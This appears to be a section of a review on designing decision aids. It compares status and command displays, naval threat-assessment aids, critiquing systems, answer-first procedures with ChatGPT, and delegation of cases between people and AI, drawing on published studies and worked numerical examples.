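The experiment showed that pilots did better with the zones than without them, but no pilot received a recommended route. Endsley and Selcon nevertheless argue that a display like theirs should be "less likely to slow down decision making" than a system that calculates the best path. Testing that claim would require a third condition with the computer's route, including some trials in which the computer had the wrong information about the enemy. The outcome is uncertain, because a pilot who follows a correct route might spend even less than 6.5 seconds in danger.

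### Describing the situation or saying what to do

Status displays describe the situation, while command displays recommend an action. In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in a simulated air-defence task in which people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Both kinds worked when they were correct. When they were wrong, people who had received recommendations did worse than people who had received only status information. The icing experiment and the command-and-control experiment by Rovira and colleagues later showed much the same pattern.

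Andre and Wickens (1992) suggested that checking a command takes effort because a person has to work backwards from the action to a situation that would justify it. A pilot told to "turn left", for example, has to work out what threat would make the turn sensible and then look for that threat. A status display shows the threat first and leaves the pilot to choose the turn. A pilot in a hurry may skip the check on a command, which saves time if the command is right but does harm if it is wrong.

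Which display is better therefore depends on how often the computer is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the computer is right, people decide correctly 90% of the time with a command display and 85% with a status display. When it is wrong, they decide correctly 40% of the time with the command display and 60% with the status display. The command display is then five percentage points better when the computer is right and twenty points worse when it is wrong, so it produces more correct decisions overall if the computer is wrong in less than 20% of cases. A designer who is more concerned about errors made when the computer is wrong than about those made when it is right would set a lower limit.

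An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives some support for showing information. People rated whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI. Those who saw the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than people with no help (p = .023). Those who saw the AI's judgement and its confidence did not do significantly better than people with no help. They did worse than those who saw the evidence (p = .043), as did people who saw a debate about the sentence (p = .003).

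The comparison may understate the value of the AI's judgements. The 280 examples were those left for human raters after cases were split between people and the AI. Such splits usually give people the cases in which the AI is least confident. If this one did, the AI's judgements would have been of little use to the raters. Showing the judgements might have helped more on a full set of cases, including the easy ones.

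### Evidence for and against a threat

The US Navy applied similar ideas to warships after two disasters with opposite causes. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark decided that an approaching aircraft was no threat, and it attacked his ship and killed members of his crew. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), these events led to Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme on decision support and training.

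An aid that only made commanders more reluctant to fire would make another Vincennes less likely and another Stark more likely. To reduce both risks, an aid has to improve commanders' ability to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones, which is called their sensitivity.

Judging whether an aircraft is a threat is difficult because each sign is ambiguous. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who flies low and slows down may be aiming a missile, or may have a harmless reason. An officer may have to consider about a dozen such signs for each of several aircraft, and the signs keep changing.

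TADMUS researchers built a prototype to help a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer with these judgements. The researchers wanted to support the officers without removing them from the decision, as Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Officers who tried earlier versions had asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the prototype let them call it up for any aircraft.

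One of the system's six modules sets out the evidence for each explanation of what an aircraft is doing. If an unidentified aircraft is descending towards the ship, the module lists the signs that fit an attack, the signs that don't, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it is attacking. An officer who has already made up his mind can still see the evidence against his view. The designers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which earlier research had found in naval personnel.

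Another module reminds officers what to do and when. In the programme's first experiments, most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. The module shows each planned action as a bar on a distance scale. The ends of the bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would work, and a moving pointer shows how far away the aircraft is.

Hutchins and colleagues call all six modules status displays, but acknowledge that several also contain elements of commands. The module with the bars shows officers what to do next, and another labels each aircraft a threat or non-threat. So although TADMUS left the decision to the officers, it did not follow Endsley and Selcon's proposal to leave out recommendations.

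They write that the prototype significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers, but give no figures. Even a large improvement would not show whether recommendations help or harm, because the prototype changed many things at once. For example, it saved time by letting an officer move the cursor over an item to see which radar an aircraft was using, instead of asking a colleague.

The layout puts the modules for a quick decision to shoot in the upper half of the screen and the detailed evidence in the lower half. An officer with only a few seconds may look just at the upper half, where he sees the threat label but not the evidence against it. He would then have little protection against a wrong label when he most needed it.

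### A computer that criticises the person's answer

A program can also wait until the user has proposed a partial or final solution and then point out problems with it. Engineers call such a program a critic. In a review, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers critics well suited to tasks where designers cannot give the program complete knowledge, and to users who do not want to give up the decision.

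Philip Smith, who had worked on the flight planner, and his colleagues tested a critic with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. These antibodies can destroy a donor's red cells, so a technologist may need to identify them before a transfusion. She mixes the patient's serum with samples of red cells that carry known antigens, the markers that antibodies attack. If a sample does not react, she can usually rule out antibodies to its antigens. But a weak antibody may produce no visible reaction, so she can mistakenly rule out an antibody that the patient has. A critic can warn her when she does so.

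In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Over four cases, those with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < .000005). This is direct evidence that professionals doing a realistic task performed better with the critiquing system than without decision support.

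The technologists with the critic also tended to do better in a case where the computer's knowledge was not fully adequate, but Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a trend, so it could be due to chance. The trend is still encouraging, because the flight planner seemed to lead more pilots into error in the case it handled badly. The researchers' explanation is that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

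Guerlain, Smith and colleagues also compared a critic with a more automated assistant in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, described in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (1996). One version of the computer system completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored her as she did those parts herself and critiqued her work. The technologists made 29% more errors with the more automated version.

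Guerlain and colleagues compared the two designs with each other, so their result does not show that the automated version caused errors that technologists would not have made alone. The other study suggests that technologists do better with a critic than without one. If they make 10 errors with the critic, they make about 13 with the automated version. Both versions then help if technologists would make 15 errors unaided, but the automated version does harm if they would make only 11. The study is good evidence for choosing the critic over the automated version, but weak evidence that automation lowers performance below what technologists achieve unaided.

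#### When criticism does harm

A critic can do harm if it persuades people to abandon right answers. If h is the share of answers that are right at first, x the share of wrong answers that the person corrects after seeing the critique, and y the share of right answers that she abandons, then

final accuracy = h + (1 − h) × x − h × y

Suppose, with invented values, that a technologist corrects 50% of her wrong answers (x) and gives up 10% of her right ones (y). If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she gains 10 percentage points and loses 8, so she ends at 82%. If she is right 95% of the time, she gains only 2.5 points and loses 9.5, ending at 88%, because she has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. A critic for experts therefore has to object very rarely when the experts are right, or the experts have to be good at recognising unjustified objections.

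Critics also slow decisions down. A critic that objects only to mistakes leaves almost nothing to read when it has no objection, but it never makes decisions faster, because the person has already done the thinking. If it objects in one case out of ten and each objection takes 6 seconds to resolve, it adds an average of 0.6 seconds per decision.

People may also treat the absence of criticism as confirmation. If a technologist and the critic both overlook weak reactions, the critic will not flag her mistake, and her added confidence in it is a form of double counting.

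### Answering before the advice appears

A critic program has to follow the user's work, and many tasks have no program that can do this. A simpler procedure is to hide ordinary advice until the person has given an answer. This should help with the problem that Layton and colleagues found, in which pilots who were given a complete route did not have to make many of the decisions that led others to think about the weather.

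*Thinking Twice* (2026) tested this procedure with ChatGPT. One group of people in the UK answered without it, another could use it throughout, and a third answered alone before they could use it and revise:

| Group | People | Average score | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 50 | 33.0 | – |
| ChatGPT throughout | 41 | 48.8 | 0.63 |
| Own answer first: initial answers | 39 | 38.5 | – |
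| Own answer first: final answers | 39 | 66.7 | 1.33 |

People who had to answer before using ChatGPT finished about 18 points ahead of those who could use it throughout. The averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 34 points for this difference, so answering first probably helped, but perhaps only a little.

Answering first may help because people then use the advice more thoughtfully, but people who answered first also used ChatGPT more. The group with ChatGPT throughout sent 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of its 41 members sent none. Some may have been satisfied with their first idea, while the other group had a separate stage in which trying ChatGPT was the obvious next step. If so, the procedure works by getting people to consult the system at all. That would help someone who has ChatGPT in another window, but not a pilot whose aid displays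 its advice automatically.

The test was also very short. Two questions worth 50 points each are the simplest explanation for all four averages and their standard deviations. The researchers excluded 20 of the original 150 people, 17 of them for inconsistencies such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had sent no prompts. If each group started with 50 people, all the exclusions came from the two groups with ChatGPT, so the remaining people may differ between groups in how carefully they worked.

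People in this experiment also had few right answers to abandon, because their first answers scored only 38.5 points. The formula for a critic implies that they corrected at least 46% of their wrong answers. An experienced clinician who is right nine times out of ten would probably gain less, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to abandon.

#### Does it help people learn?

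People who form their own view first might also keep their skills better, which would matter if the aid later failed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a test of a related procedure, in which researchers randomly assigned 552 adults in the United States to one of three ways of practising on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with the sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged sixteen new claims with evidence but no AI answer.

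People who saw the evidence first did no better than those who saw the answer first. Their odds of being right were 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the answer-first group were right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would be right about 65% of the time. The difference is not quite significant, but the interval almost rules out a benefit from seeing the evidence first.

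The AI's judgements were always correct in this study, so the study does not show which order protects people better from bad advice. The groups also differed in whether people committed to an initial answer, whether they revised it, and what feedback they saw. Still, the result suggests that making people look at the evidence first does not always teach them to judge it.

#### Time and weighting

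Answering before seeing the advice always takes longer than working alone, because the person does the usual work and then considers the advice. Judging by people's times in the experiment with spoken medical recommendations, an AI that contradicted them one time in five would add about 3.4 seconds per case. A radiologist has time for that, but a pilot with a missile in the air may not have time to answer both before and after the advice.

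Having people answer before they see the advice does not ensure that they give it the right weight. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' study answered first, yet they often gave the AI's advice too much or too little weight. A first answer preserves what a person thought before seeing the advice, but the person still has to decide whether to believe that answer or the advice.

### Advice in some cases only

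A designer can also withhold advice in cases where it is unlikely to help. This saves reading time and could prevent losses like those of the radiologists, who did worse when they saw uncertain predictions. The computer has to select these cases, because leaving people to ask for advice can itself lower performance, as Aretz and colleagues found in their simulated flights.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* describes a system that learns from people's past decisions when advice is likely to help, and gives it only then. In its experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than with advice on every case. The system needs records of what people decide with and without advice, along with the right answers. A hospital could collect these for common diagnoses, but an air force has few records of real combat.

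Such a system is also limited to what the computer can observe. The computer can learn that pilots are generally good at recognising growing storms, but it may be unable to detect that a particular pilot has seen a cloud growing outside his window and needs no advice about it.

#### Handing over whole cases

The most radical way to avoid the work of combining two judgements is to give each case to either the person or the computer. In signal detection terms, this can cost very little. Take the earlier example of a person and an aid with opposite strengths, each with a d′ of 2.5 in the half of cases where the other has 0.5:

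| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone or aid alone | 75% |
| Equal weight to both in every case | 86% |
| Each case goes to whichever is stronger | 89% |
| Best combination | 90% |

Delegation comes within one percentage point of the best combination without anyone having to weigh advice. It works here because the weaker of the two, operator or system, would add almost nothing. If both had a d′ of 1.5 in every case and made independent errors, delegation would leave accuracy at 77%, while the best combination would reach 86%.

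Delegation also requires someone or something to sort the cases. In the example with opposite strengths, a case that goes to the weaker of the two is answered correctly only 60% of the time. The sorting has to be correct about 87% of the time for delegation to match giving both judgements equal weight. Real operators often do worse than equal weighting, so less accurate sorting might still improve results in practice.

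Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for the radiologists also favour giving many X-rays to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. They based these calculations on the experiment's data and did not test this division of cases in a hospital. Radiologists who read only the difficult X-rays might tire sooner or lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like.

*Human-AI Complementarity* suggests that designers can let the AI decide some cases alone and help people with the rest, since the AI's evidence improved people's accuracy on the cases left to them. People then have to consider that evidence only in those cases, but no person checks for the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides alone.

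Brittleness makes this last point serious. Designers usually divide cases by letting the computer decide those in which it is confident. But the flight planner treated the weather forecast as certain, so it assigned no uncertainty to the gap between the two storms. A rule based on its confidence would probably have let it decide that case alone, even though six of the ten pilots who received its suggestion automatically rejected it.
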